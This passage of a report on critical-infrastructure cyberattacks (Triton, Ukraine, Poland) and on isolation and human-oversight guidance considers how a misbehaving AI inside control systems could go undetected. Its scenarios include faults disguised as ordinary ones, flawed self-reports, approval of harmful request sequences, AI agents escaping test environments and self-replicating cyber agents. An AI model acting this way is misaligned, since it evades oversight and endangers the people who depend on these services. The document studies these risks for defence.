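The 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia, involved an indirect connection of this kind. Malware that researchers later named Triton reached the plant's safety controllers, which exist only to shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. It is good practice to keep such controllers separate from the computers that run the plant, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that here they shared a network. That network could be reached from the company's office computers, which, according to E&E News, the attackers had entered through a badly configured firewall.

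The controllers had another barrier, a switch turned with a physical key that either allows or blocks changes to the controller's program. A remote attacker cannot turn the key, but somebody had reportedly left the switches on six of the controllers in the position that allows changes.

It isn't certain why this happened. The host of Darknet Diaries, a podcast that covered the case with people who had responded to it, guesses that the cause was laziness, since the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. An engineer who followed the rule would have to walk out to turn the key, return to make the change, and walk out again to turn the key back, spending half an hour walking for each change. People might easily start to skip the last trip. The switch still worked as its designers intended, and the plant could have checked its position every day at almost no cost. Chemical Processing's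 *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* similarly argues that simple procedures and control over changes could help prevent this kind of attack with very little investment.

Staff had an early warning and misread it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) gives this timeline:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May | Attackers enter the office network |
| 2 June | The malware accidentally triggers one safety controller and the refinery stops |
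| About 9 June | The refinery restarts after engineers diagnose a mechanical fault |
| 4 August | Six safety controllers shut the refinery down |
| 14 August | The refinery restarts, having lost about $938,000 in revenue |
| November | The security company Dragos publishes an analysis that explains the attack |

The restart in June gave the attackers two more months inside the plant. Gruetzemacher warns about this kind of mistake in AI incidents. The laboratory lists 41 signs of the attack that existed before August, and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It thinks following these up could have cut the time to understand the attack to less than ten days.

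Nothing broke in either shutdown, although Dragos believes the attack could have caused major damage and killed people. A fail-safe seems to have prevented this in August. The safety controllers use duplicate processors that check each other's programs, and when a check failed, the controllers shut the plant down without anyone having to notice a problem or make a decision. The key switch and the separation between networks both depended on people maintaining them over years, and both had lapsed.

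The fail-safe stopped the plant but did not show why. At Natanz and at Petro Rabigh, staff noticed that something had gone wrong but attributed it to an ordinary cause. An AI that caused occasional faults in a complicated plant might go undetected for the same reason, particularly if the plant already had many faults.

### What isolation costs an attacker

Air gaps are still useful. Albright and colleagues think Stuxnet could have taken months to get from the first computers it infected in Iran to the plant's controls. A long delay gives defenders more time to find the malware, although they did not use that time here.

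Isolation probably also made the operation more expensive. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) uses Stuxnet to argue that attackers lose much of their usual advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. According to a discussion of the article by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, the attackers likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran likely spent only tens of millions on defence.

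Those figures cover the whole operation, so they don't show how much of the cost came from the air gap. Some of the money was spent learning how that particular plant worked, which an attacker with a live connection would also have had to do. Cost may not have mattered much to either side, since each seems to have valued the outcome at around $10 billion a year. A town's water system is a far less valuable target, so even a modest extra cost might lead an attacker to choose another one.

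Langner is more pessimistic. He argues that later attackers can reuse Stuxnet's methods without a government's resources, and he lists reliance on air gaps among the signs that people have misunderstood the attack. His first point is somewhat persuasive, because developing a new kind of attack usually takes more resources than copying one. But if copying were easy, the public record would probably contain more cases of physical damage on isolated networks.

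AI could lower some of these costs. Models that write software well can presumably write malware too, so an attacker would spend less on skilled programmers. Models would help less with finding out how a particular plant works, since engineers often keep that knowledge in their heads. An air gap would also remove much of an AI's speed advantage, because an AI outside it has to wait for somebody to carry something across and may never learn what happened.

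### AI models on disconnected networks

That protection depends on the AI being outside the isolated network. Armed forces and governments increasingly install and run AI models on computers inside classified networks, which they keep separate from the public internet. The AI is then on the same side of the gap as the systems it serves.

The US military was already replacing one set of such models with another in 2026. In September it was poised to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Officials also described early deployments of leading models that developers had tuned for military use. For everyday unclassified office work, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools in August after months of security testing, according to *The US military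 gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. They describe AI as now being at the heart of American warfighting. How much harm a model could do in such a role depends mainly on what the platform allows it to change and who checks its work.

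If an armed force installed a model on an isolated network to manage spare parts, the air gap would stop an outsider from sending the model live instructions. It would also make it hard for the model to copy itself to the internet or attack an outside company, which is a benefit now that AI agents have got out of a test environment. But the gap would not stop the model from deleting stock records or sending the wrong parts to a base, because the model needs access to those records to do its job.

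An AI model also enters an isolated network differently from the Natanz malware. Staff install the model deliberately, after testing it, whereas somebody probably carried the malware in without knowing it. Once the model is inside, its developer can't easily watch what it does or send a quick correction, so the network's operators have to do more of the monitoring themselves.

A model that manages a stock of parts and also writes the daily report on it could easily repeat the problem with the displays at Natanz, because an officer who reads only the report is relying on the model to report its own mistakes. A log that the model cannot edit and occasional counts of the parts on the shelf would help. Giving the model only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for large shipments, would limit the damage further.

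Removing a model may take time as well. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic was still unfinished in September, even though officials had fast-tracked it. A unit that needs weeks to replace its model would probably hesitate to switch it off on suspicion alone, unless it had kept another way of doing the work.

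## The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 and restoring a grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies could still operate the grid by hand, so crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on within hours. Lee found the case reassuring for this reason. Normal remote control took months to return.

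### The attack of December 2015

The companies were Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, each of which distributes electricity in one region. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) puts the first loss of power at 3:30 p.m. in the Ivano-Frankivsk region. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with company staff. The US government blames Russian state attackers.

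The attackers opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations. Unlike the operators at Natanz, whose screens looked normal, staff noticed immediately, but they couldn't do anything about it from the control room. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a longer account by the US government's team for industrial control systems, describes operators watching the attackers' actions on their screens after their own keyboards and mice had stopped working. A human on the loop needs to be able to stop the system as well as watch it.

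The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers at all three companies and damaged communications equipment at substations beyond the manufacturer's ability to repair it. One company lost its internal telephone links to regional offices and substations. Another received so many calls that customers had trouble reporting outages.

The crews still restored power by switching substations from automatic to manual mode and closing the breakers by hand. At Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations had gone offline and 80,000 customers had lost power. The company restored service to all of them by 6:56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the intrusion began. Across the three companies, restoration took three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by SANS, a US cybersecurity training organisation.

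The customers' emergency lasted an evening, but the companies then had to run their networks without control computers they could trust. ICS-CERT reported on 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, that all three were still operating under constraints. Sobczak and Behr write that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the cut was short and reached a small share of the country's consumers. Mild weather also limited the harm. Temperatures in parts of Ukraine rose above 10°C that day, whereas the December average in Kyiv is about −2°C. Many people were used to power cuts, and hospitals kept backup generators. A six-hour cut during a hard frost, in a city unused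 to losing power, could have done much more harm.

### The shorter cut in Kyiv

A year later, on 18 December 2016, an outage at a single station near Kyiv cut power to a fifth of the capital, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports that engineers at Ukrenergo, the national grid company, switched to manual mode, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour.

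The second cut was not obviously smaller. A fifth of a city of nearly three million is more than half a million people, and 225,000 customers could be about as many, since one customer is often a whole household. It was probably shorter because the engineers had one station to deal with instead of more than 50. As a rough rule:

restoration time ≈ substations × hours per substation ÷ crews

Manual restoration takes longer as an attack spreads to more substations, but an attacker with remote control can open 500 breakers almost as quickly as 50. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs an hour to reach a substation and reconnect it. They could restore one substation in an hour and 50 in five hours, which is close to what happened in the two Ukrainian cases. Restoring 500 would take them 50 hours without a break. The crew numbers are invented, and real crews would start with the substations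 that serve the most people.

### What made manual restoration possible

The Ukrainian crews could close breakers by hand at the substations, without a command from the control room or a working data link, and they knew how to do it safely. Published accounts describe wrecked computers and communications devices but no damage to breakers, transformers or power lines. The company would still need a working data link before it could go back to remote control.

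ICS-CERT found that the power companies had no plan for a control system being used against them, and credited their quick recovery to their experience of running the network manually. CISA now tells operators to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". That advice would apply equally to a misbehaving AI and a human intruder.

A shortage of workers is the most likely obstacle to restoring a more automated grid by hand. A company can add remote control to a breaker and keep the manual handle, but saving labour is one of the main reasons to add it, so the handle may still be there after the crews who knew how to use it have gone. Some newer equipment may also lack practical manual controls. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might be unable to use the Ukrainians' manual methods to restore large parts of their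 systems, and ICS-CERT noted that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's does. Neither estimates how many substations would be affected or how many more workers would be needed.

E-ISAC and SANS think the Ukrainian companies were attractive targets partly because they had automated enough of their network for someone to open breakers remotely. The companies seem to have been fortunate that their staff still had the skills to run the grid by hand, even though they used remote control every day. Companies elsewhere may have passed through the same stage and lost those skills without noticing.

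Whether the hardware survives depends more on the attacker than on how automated the grid is. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, even skilled crews with working manual controls would have had to wait for replacements.

Better detection might have made manual restoration unnecessary. The attackers may have been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. ICS-CERT interviewed six Ukrainian organisations that attackers had entered. Only one followed ICS-CERT's recommended practices for monitoring industrial networks, and it was not among the three that lost power. This is weak evidence that monitoring works, because an organisation picked at random from the six would have had an even chance of keeping its power.

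### The American programme on analogue and manual controls

The Ukrainian case persuaded several US senators that the American grid might need some older technology. Angus King, Jim Risch and two colleagues introduced a bill in June 2016. After two more attempts, it became law in December 2019 as the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, part of that year's defence authorisation. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the bill, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), argues that the 2015 attack could well have been worse, and notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

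The sponsors wanted to study replacing some automated systems with low-tech backups, such as manual procedures. An attacker would then have to touch the equipment, as the Office of Senator Jim Risch (2019) explained when he reintroduced the bill. Some engineers had already argued for this. E&E News quotes Michael Assante, who also worked on the SANS analyses, and two colleagues praising old analogue relays, which protect a circuit without relying on software. The drawback is that a utility with 1,000 of these relays also has to visit each one to change its settings.

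The Act set up a two-year pilot programme in the Energy Department's national laboratories. Under the enacted text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the laboratories were to evaluate ways of isolating and defending the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the Act gave federal agencies no new power to regulate them. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, an engineering strategy and reports to Congress.

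That is a small sum for a national grid. In 2017 the Energy Department told senators it had spent more than $210 million on cybersecurity research since 2010. It supported the bill's goals but pointed out that many companies already assessed their critical systems, partly because mandatory standards required it. Assessing a system is much cheaper than installing a manual backup and training people to use it, so the department's point only partly answered the senators' concern.

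Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists these results: a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, a model layout for electricity companies' control networks, 20 categories of weakness in industrial systems, and a national strategy, which the Energy Department published in June 2022. Under the strategy, engineers would consider cybersecurity from the start when designing equipment with digital connections. An engineer who followed it might well keep a manual handle, but the list includes no analogue or manual control that a utility has tested or installed.

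The bill's aim had also shifted a little by the time it passed. In January 2019 Senator Jim Risch's office wrote of replacing automated systems with manual procedures. In December it wrote of replacing networked systems with "less complex connections", which a company can do without training anyone to work by hand.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and severe cold, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two combined heat and power plants, which produce electricity and heat homes. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

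| Target | What the attack disrupted | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 wind and solar farms | Communication with grid operators and remote control | Electricity generation |
| Large plant heating almost 500,000 customers | Little, because security software blocked the malware that would have destroyed data | Heat supply |
| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and a water treatment system, briefly | Heat and electricity for customers |

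The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after attackers wrecked their remote-control equipment, because losing remote control does not in itself switch anything off. SANS had made the same point about Ukraine, that a grid can keep delivering power without its control computers until a switch changes position. The attackers in Ukraine cut the power by opening breakers.

The attackers might have been able to do more. CERT Polska thinks their access was enough to put generation at risk, but that the grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 sites had stopped. That is reassuring, but we can infer little from 30 fairly small sites on one winter day about an attack on 300.

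The large plant was a closer call. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. Given the number, the minister probably meant this plant. Because the security software worked, nobody found out how long the staff could have kept the heat on without their computers.

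The attack did stop machinery at the smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, dates the attacker's activity that day from about 5:30 a.m. to 10:10 a.m. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, while the attacker was still in the network. They reset the affected controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat.

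The staff did this without knowing that anyone had attacked them. Maintenance was under way, and they assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. Workers at Natanz and Petro Rabigh made similar misjudgements with serious consequences, but here the error did little immediate harm because reloading a good copy of the program fixes the problem whoever caused it. However, resetting the controllers erased their records, which made the investigation harder, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The agency took up the case only because the plant had reported the stoppage for information and the agency knew of the other attacks that day. A plant that copied its records to a separate machine could recover quickly without losing the evidence investigators need.

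Accounts differ on who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as connected to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to another group. The Record reports a formal attribution to the same service in July 2026, though CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

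### Attackers that return or spread

Switching to manual mode protects against a second attack through the same computers, because a remote command presumably cannot move a breaker that a crew has taken off remote control. The attackers sent Ukrainian energy companies more malicious emails in January 2016, but Sobczak and Behr, writing in July 2016, knew of no further disruption.

Attackers targeted Ukraine's grid again in 2022. Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine* describes the attempt, which was against a company in a region of more than two million people. Ukraine's computer emergency response team announced that defenders had stopped it before any blackout. But the team had earlier said in a private notice that nine substations temporarily lost power, so the defence may have been less complete than it publicly announced. The known attacks on Ukraine's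 grid came months or years apart, which gave the companies time to recover and learn. These attacks are therefore poor evidence about an attacker that tries again every night.

Such an attacker could force a company to stay in manual mode for a long time. Assante asked how a utility would know, after an attack, that no other malware remained in its equipment. Until it knows, it needs people at the substations. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers. Fifty substations would need about 210 workers and 500 would need about 2,100, before allowing for holidays or illness. A company might manage this for a few weeks by cancelling leave and borrowing staff, but probably not for a year.

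Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, imagine an AI attacker that would create this problem. It would copy itself across many networks and repair its losses, so defenders could never be sure they had removed it all. They recommend dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual overrides, and ensuring that water and energy systems can fall back on local human control, but they do not want a general return to manual work. They think operators often lack these backups because of the cost, or because they trust their outer defences too much.

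They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and acknowledged that running one across scattered computers would be slow and difficult. But their advice doesn't depend on these details. Manual controls are among the few safeguards that don't weaken as attackers get cleverer, because software can't physically operate them. An attacker can still interfere with the people who do, as the attackers did in 2015 when they disrupted the power companies' telephones.

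In the Polish case, the attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm that had no direct relationship with it, through a private mobile network that the industry had treated as secure. CERT Polska now advises energy companies to treat such networks as untrusted. The attack was also partly, and rather crudely, automated. At the wind and solar farms, when an attempt on one device failed, the attack apparently skipped the remaining devices in that part of the network. An AI agent that could adapt would be more likely to try the remaining devices.

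None of these attacks cut power across a whole country. In 2015 the rest of Ukraine's grid was still live, so the crews only had to reconnect their customers to it. If the whole grid had gone down, closing a breaker would only have connected one dead line to another. Engineers would have had to restart power stations, many of which need outside electricity to start, and then add customers gradually while keeping supply and demand in balance. That takes close coordination between distant sites, which is difficult when the control computers are down and the telephones are unreliable.

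## Official guidance since 2025 on disconnection and human control of AI

In October 2025 Australia advised the operators of its power, water and other vital services to prepare to run for three months with their control systems disconnected from all other networks. The United States launched its own version in May 2026, and in July the two countries published joint instructions with international partners. All of this advice is voluntary and concerns human attackers. Other guidance covers AI that operators install in their own control systems, and the European Union has passed a law on human oversight of some of this AI.

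### Three months of running alone

Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* guidance, operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. They may have to cut back less important work. For example, a water company might keep treating and pumping water but stop sending bills.

Operators need the second goal because an attacker may already be inside their systems when they disconnect. Isolation stops the attacker from sending new commands but leaves any malware in place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore asks operators to keep tested offline copies of their software, settings and procedures, and to decide which spare parts to store and where. Such preparation would have helped the Ukrainian power companies, which restored electricity by hand within hours but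 spent months without control computers they could trust.

CISA announced the American version on 5 May 2026 for all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, according to ComplexDiscovery. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", so a company that could last only a few weeks might meet the American target but fall well short of the Australian one.

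CISA says operators should assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet, vendors and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their OT. The guidance comes amid fears that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to deter interference in an invasion of Taiwan. CISA has begun assessing a few operators in a pilot, but layoffs and retirements have reduced staff at the regional offices that do much of this work. The agency has approval to hire 329 people to fill critical vacancies across the organisation.

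### From shared equipment to complete isolation

The joint guidance of 28 July 2026 explains how to prepare. CISA (2026) describes physical isolation as the most effective way to reduce the risk, with other measures as temporary support for operators that cannot achieve it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that the critical service needs.
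2. Identify the customers that matter most, such as military bases and lifeline services, and set a target for how much power or water they will get.
3. Group systems by their importance and their exposure to threats.
4. Record every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities.
5. Build points at which staff can disconnect the vital systems.
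6. Write an isolation plan, test it and keep a paper copy.

The fifth step requires physical separation first, because equipment shared with other networks, such as switches, routers or servers, can make disconnection useless or harmful. Suppose a power company's control room uses a server in the head office to check passwords. Cutting the link to the office stops an attacker there from reaching the control room, but it may also stop everyone from logging in. Shared clocks, backups and data storage can cause similar problems.

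A company does not have to disconnect everything at once. The guidance gives a five-stage plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The last column below adds a plausible example of the extra work at each stage:

| Stage | What the company disconnects | Possible extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Engineers travel from home to the site |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from inside the company's premises | Engineers walk to the control room |
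| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Staff carry production figures to the office |
| 4 | Less important links to other OT networks | Operators telephone neighbouring companies |
| 5 | Every remaining link | The company coordinates all outside work by hand |

The company should decide in advance what will trigger each stage. The early stages cause little disruption, so managers can order them on weak evidence, while keeping the later ones for a serious threat.

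The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because partial tests can miss dependencies. For example, a pumping station might get its time signal from a treatment plant, which gets its own from the pumping station's backup clock. Each site could pass a test that left the link between them in place, but both could fail when the company cut every link.

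Three months is long enough for the known drawbacks of isolation to build up, including missed updates, less outside monitoring and infected removable media. The operator has to deal with them again when it reconnects. The machines that scan removable media for malware may also miss updates, so they could become less effective while staff are using them most.

### What the plan would do about a misbehaving AI

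CI Fortify names state-backed groups and criminals as the threat. The 2025 document lists five groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea. Neither that document nor the joint guidance discusses an AI that acts against its own operator.

Isolation should work against an AI outside the network much as it does against a human attacker. For an AI that the operator uses, the result depends on where the AI runs. If a power company rents a model that runs in a vendor's data centre, the third stage of the plan cuts the link to it. The model can then do no further harm through that link, but the company loses the work the model was doing. If the model runs on a computer inside the control network, even the fifth stage leaves it in place with the same access.

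The company would then have to remove the model and rebuild the systems it had changed. Reloading a clean copy works well against malware but may not help if the model itself is faulty, because the copy would have the same fault. Staff would need a version of the control system that works without the AI.

The triggers would also need to change. An operator can tighten its defences as an international crisis worsens, but an AI might start to misbehave without any such warning. Suitable triggers could include a command outside the AI's permitted range or a mismatch between its reports and the readings from a separate gauge.

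The three-month target is still useful because an operator that meets it can manage that long without cloud-hosted AI, which isolation would cut off. This makes it a demanding test of whether people can take over from AI, although nobody seems to have designed it as one. A company could avoid the test by moving the AI inside the isolated network.

### How many operators could run by hand

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep working through disruption a central aim. The coalition, an industry group, based its 18 recommendations on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It is concerned about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than existing defences can respond.

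As evidence of poor readiness, the coalition cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure comes from the ninth annual survey of industrial security, which SANS (2026) presented a week earlier.

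The survey covered 696 practitioners. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the question, which was about keeping critical processes in "safe production in manual mode" for more than 48 hours without a central control system. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable of this, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The other 11% presumably said they could not.

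It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 85% of plants would fail. If everyone who didn't know worked at a fully capable plant, the share of respondents at such plants would be 55%. If their plants were like those of the respondents who did know, it would be 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because a plant that can run by hand for days has usually practised doing so, and its staff would tend to know.

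The survey counted individual respondents rather than plants, and they were probably not a random sample of the industry. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored it and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. These vendors have an interest in alarming results, though this answer suggests a need for operator training more than for monitoring tools.

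The question also differs from the goal of CI Fortify, because an isolated plant can still use its own control computers, whereas a plant in manual mode has lost them. The 15% figure is better evidence about the fallback that operators would need if isolation failed, and 48 hours is quite a low standard for that fallback. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days and another 11% did so for one to three months, so at least 42% caused outages of more than a week. The longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year, according to *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

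Senior managers were much more confident. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Some 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because the executives answered a different question and SANS has not said how many of them there were. But the executives' optimism does not seem to be based on much practice. Zorz reports that only 58% of their organisations' exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to attend, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

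Many operators may not yet be ready for the first steps of CI Fortify either. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports a survey by the equipment maker Honeywell of more than 600 industrial security leaders, in which 88% called their security programmes mature but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT. A company without an inventory will struggle to list the connections it needs to cut.

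Network data suggest a similar problem. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). But segments vary greatly in importance, and CI Fortify asks operators to isolate only the vital ones. It also lets operators stay connected in normal times, provided they can disconnect when needed.

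### Rules for AI inside control systems

Agencies from seven countries addressed AI in control rooms and plants in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA and its partners warn that AI models can drift and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. Drift can happen even when the software doesn't change. For example, a model trained on data from a new pump may give worse advice as the pump wears out.

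According to a catalogue summary of CISA's guidance, the principles encourage operators to check that they have a real need for AI, monitor its performance continuously and set up clear human-in-the-loop processes. The principles are advisory, so each operator decides which actions need approval.

Human approval may be hard to do well. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* argues that a harmful AI agent can look exactly like one doing its job until the outcome is clear. Someone who sees one normal-looking request at a time might approve a harmful sequence. The same article describes a November 2024 US framework that covers attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures in an AI's design or implementation. The last category comes closest to misbehaving AI, though it fits errors better than an AI with its own aims.

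People may also have to take over when the work is hardest. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can handle uncertainty that resembles its training data but struggles when one failure sets off others in ways its training did not cover. They recommend limits on what the AI may do alone. If they are right, staff need more practice with rare, confusing failures than with routine ones.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system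 must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so a system with a human on the loop could comply. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and not for power or water. Article 14 also does not require an operator to show that staff could do the AI's work after stopping it, so a water company could have a working stop button but no staff who know how to run the pumps without the AI.

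The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for these systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act excludes AI that serves only military purposes, so it does not cover weapons.

In the United States, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would increase reliance on AI and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

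Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, while the power grid and telecommunications networks increasingly need AI. A power cut could therefore disable an AI that engineers wanted to use to restore power. Their recommendations to federal and state governments and businesses are not binding.

### Testing people before relying on AI

The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* proposes that public bodies, including electricity authorities, write safeguards into the contract when they buy a high-impact AI system. These include a log of the AI's decisions and a procedure for people to override it and undo its effects. The institute argues that such terms are far harder to demand once the buyer depends on the system.

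Staff may be unable to carry out a written procedure, so a stricter contract could require them to run the service without the AI for several days before the AI goes live, and to repeat the test every year. The first test should be fairly easy because the staff were doing the work until recently. Later tests would be more informative because they would show whether staff were losing the skill.

Advice on cyberattacks already recommends similar exercises. Muncaster reports that SANS recommends testing plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation in drills, according to Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's analysis. An operator could use the same drill to practise losing its AI, at little extra cost.

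Such tests are still uncommon. In the SANS survey, 29% of respondents said their organisations tested their plans at least annually, and 16% said they had never formally tested them. Among organisations that tested annually and included control systems in their wider recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day of an attack, compared with 27% of all respondents.

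That gap is weak evidence that testing speeds up recovery. Both figures are the respondents' own estimates, and organisations that test may have more money and staff. Hinton also cites research by the data security company Cohesity that found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. The stronger reason to test is that an operator can find out before an emergency whether it can run by hand.

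### Cost and old equipment

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, agrees with the coalition's recommendations but doubts that many operators can follow them. He told The IT Nerd that the industry needed this advice 15 or 20 years ago. Some old systems are very hard to replace, and operators cannot isolate others without creating serious problems. Taking a system offline to install a safeguard could interrupt power, water or health care.

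The joint guidance accepts part of this objection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that complete isolation may not be feasible for operators with scattered sites or services that need the internet, but that each step towards it brings some benefit. It advises these operators to strengthen the boundary around their OT, encrypt links that pass through other companies' networks, and prepare to rebuild vital systems quickly. Encryption can't keep a link working if the network carrying it fails, so they also need a plan for losing the link.

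How much service an operator can maintain also depends on the sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that an energy company with reduced capacity can choose to supply one customer over another, but that water systems do not work that way, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A power company might meet its target by supplying a hospital and disconnecting a shopping centre, while a water company may have to keep much more of its network running to supply the same hospital.

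Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these safeguards would cost. The joint guidance says they will take time and money, and the coalition wants better cybersecurity funding for operators that cannot afford them. One argument for the spending is that the same preparations help in storms and accidents, so the risk of an attack need not justify the whole cost. Pendleton and colleagues add that changes will become much more expensive once AI is built into the systems. This seems right for design choices such as manual valves, which are much cheaper to include in a new plant than to add to an old one.

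Staff may be the largest continuing cost. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is close, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people to do essential work. A reserve would keep enough of those skills available, but employers would be paying for people they seldom needed. Competitors that didn't pay would have lower costs, so a voluntary reserve might not last without public money or a rule that applied to everyone.

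In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations are using AI or other automation to make up for possible staff shortages. They most often use it to detect threats, which does not directly replace the people who can run a plant by hand. If companies also used it to operate the plant, a staff shortage would make it harder for them to run the plant without it.

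## The 2010 flash crash, its automatic pause and its cancelled trades

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next ten. Computer programs did most of the trading, too fast for anyone to work out what was happening. This "flash crash" is the best-known test of how a market copes when automated trading goes wrong. It is relevant here because Gruetzemacher cites stock exchanges as evidence that circuit breakers for AI would be practical.

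Three separate events made up what accounts of the day often describe as a single recovery. An automatic rule paused one futures market for five seconds, which stopped prices there from falling further. Ordinary buyers then brought prices back up, which helped everyone who still owned their shares. People who had sold at the bottom got nothing from the rebound, but exchanges helped some of them that evening by cancelling 20,761 trades.

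### From 2:32 to the close

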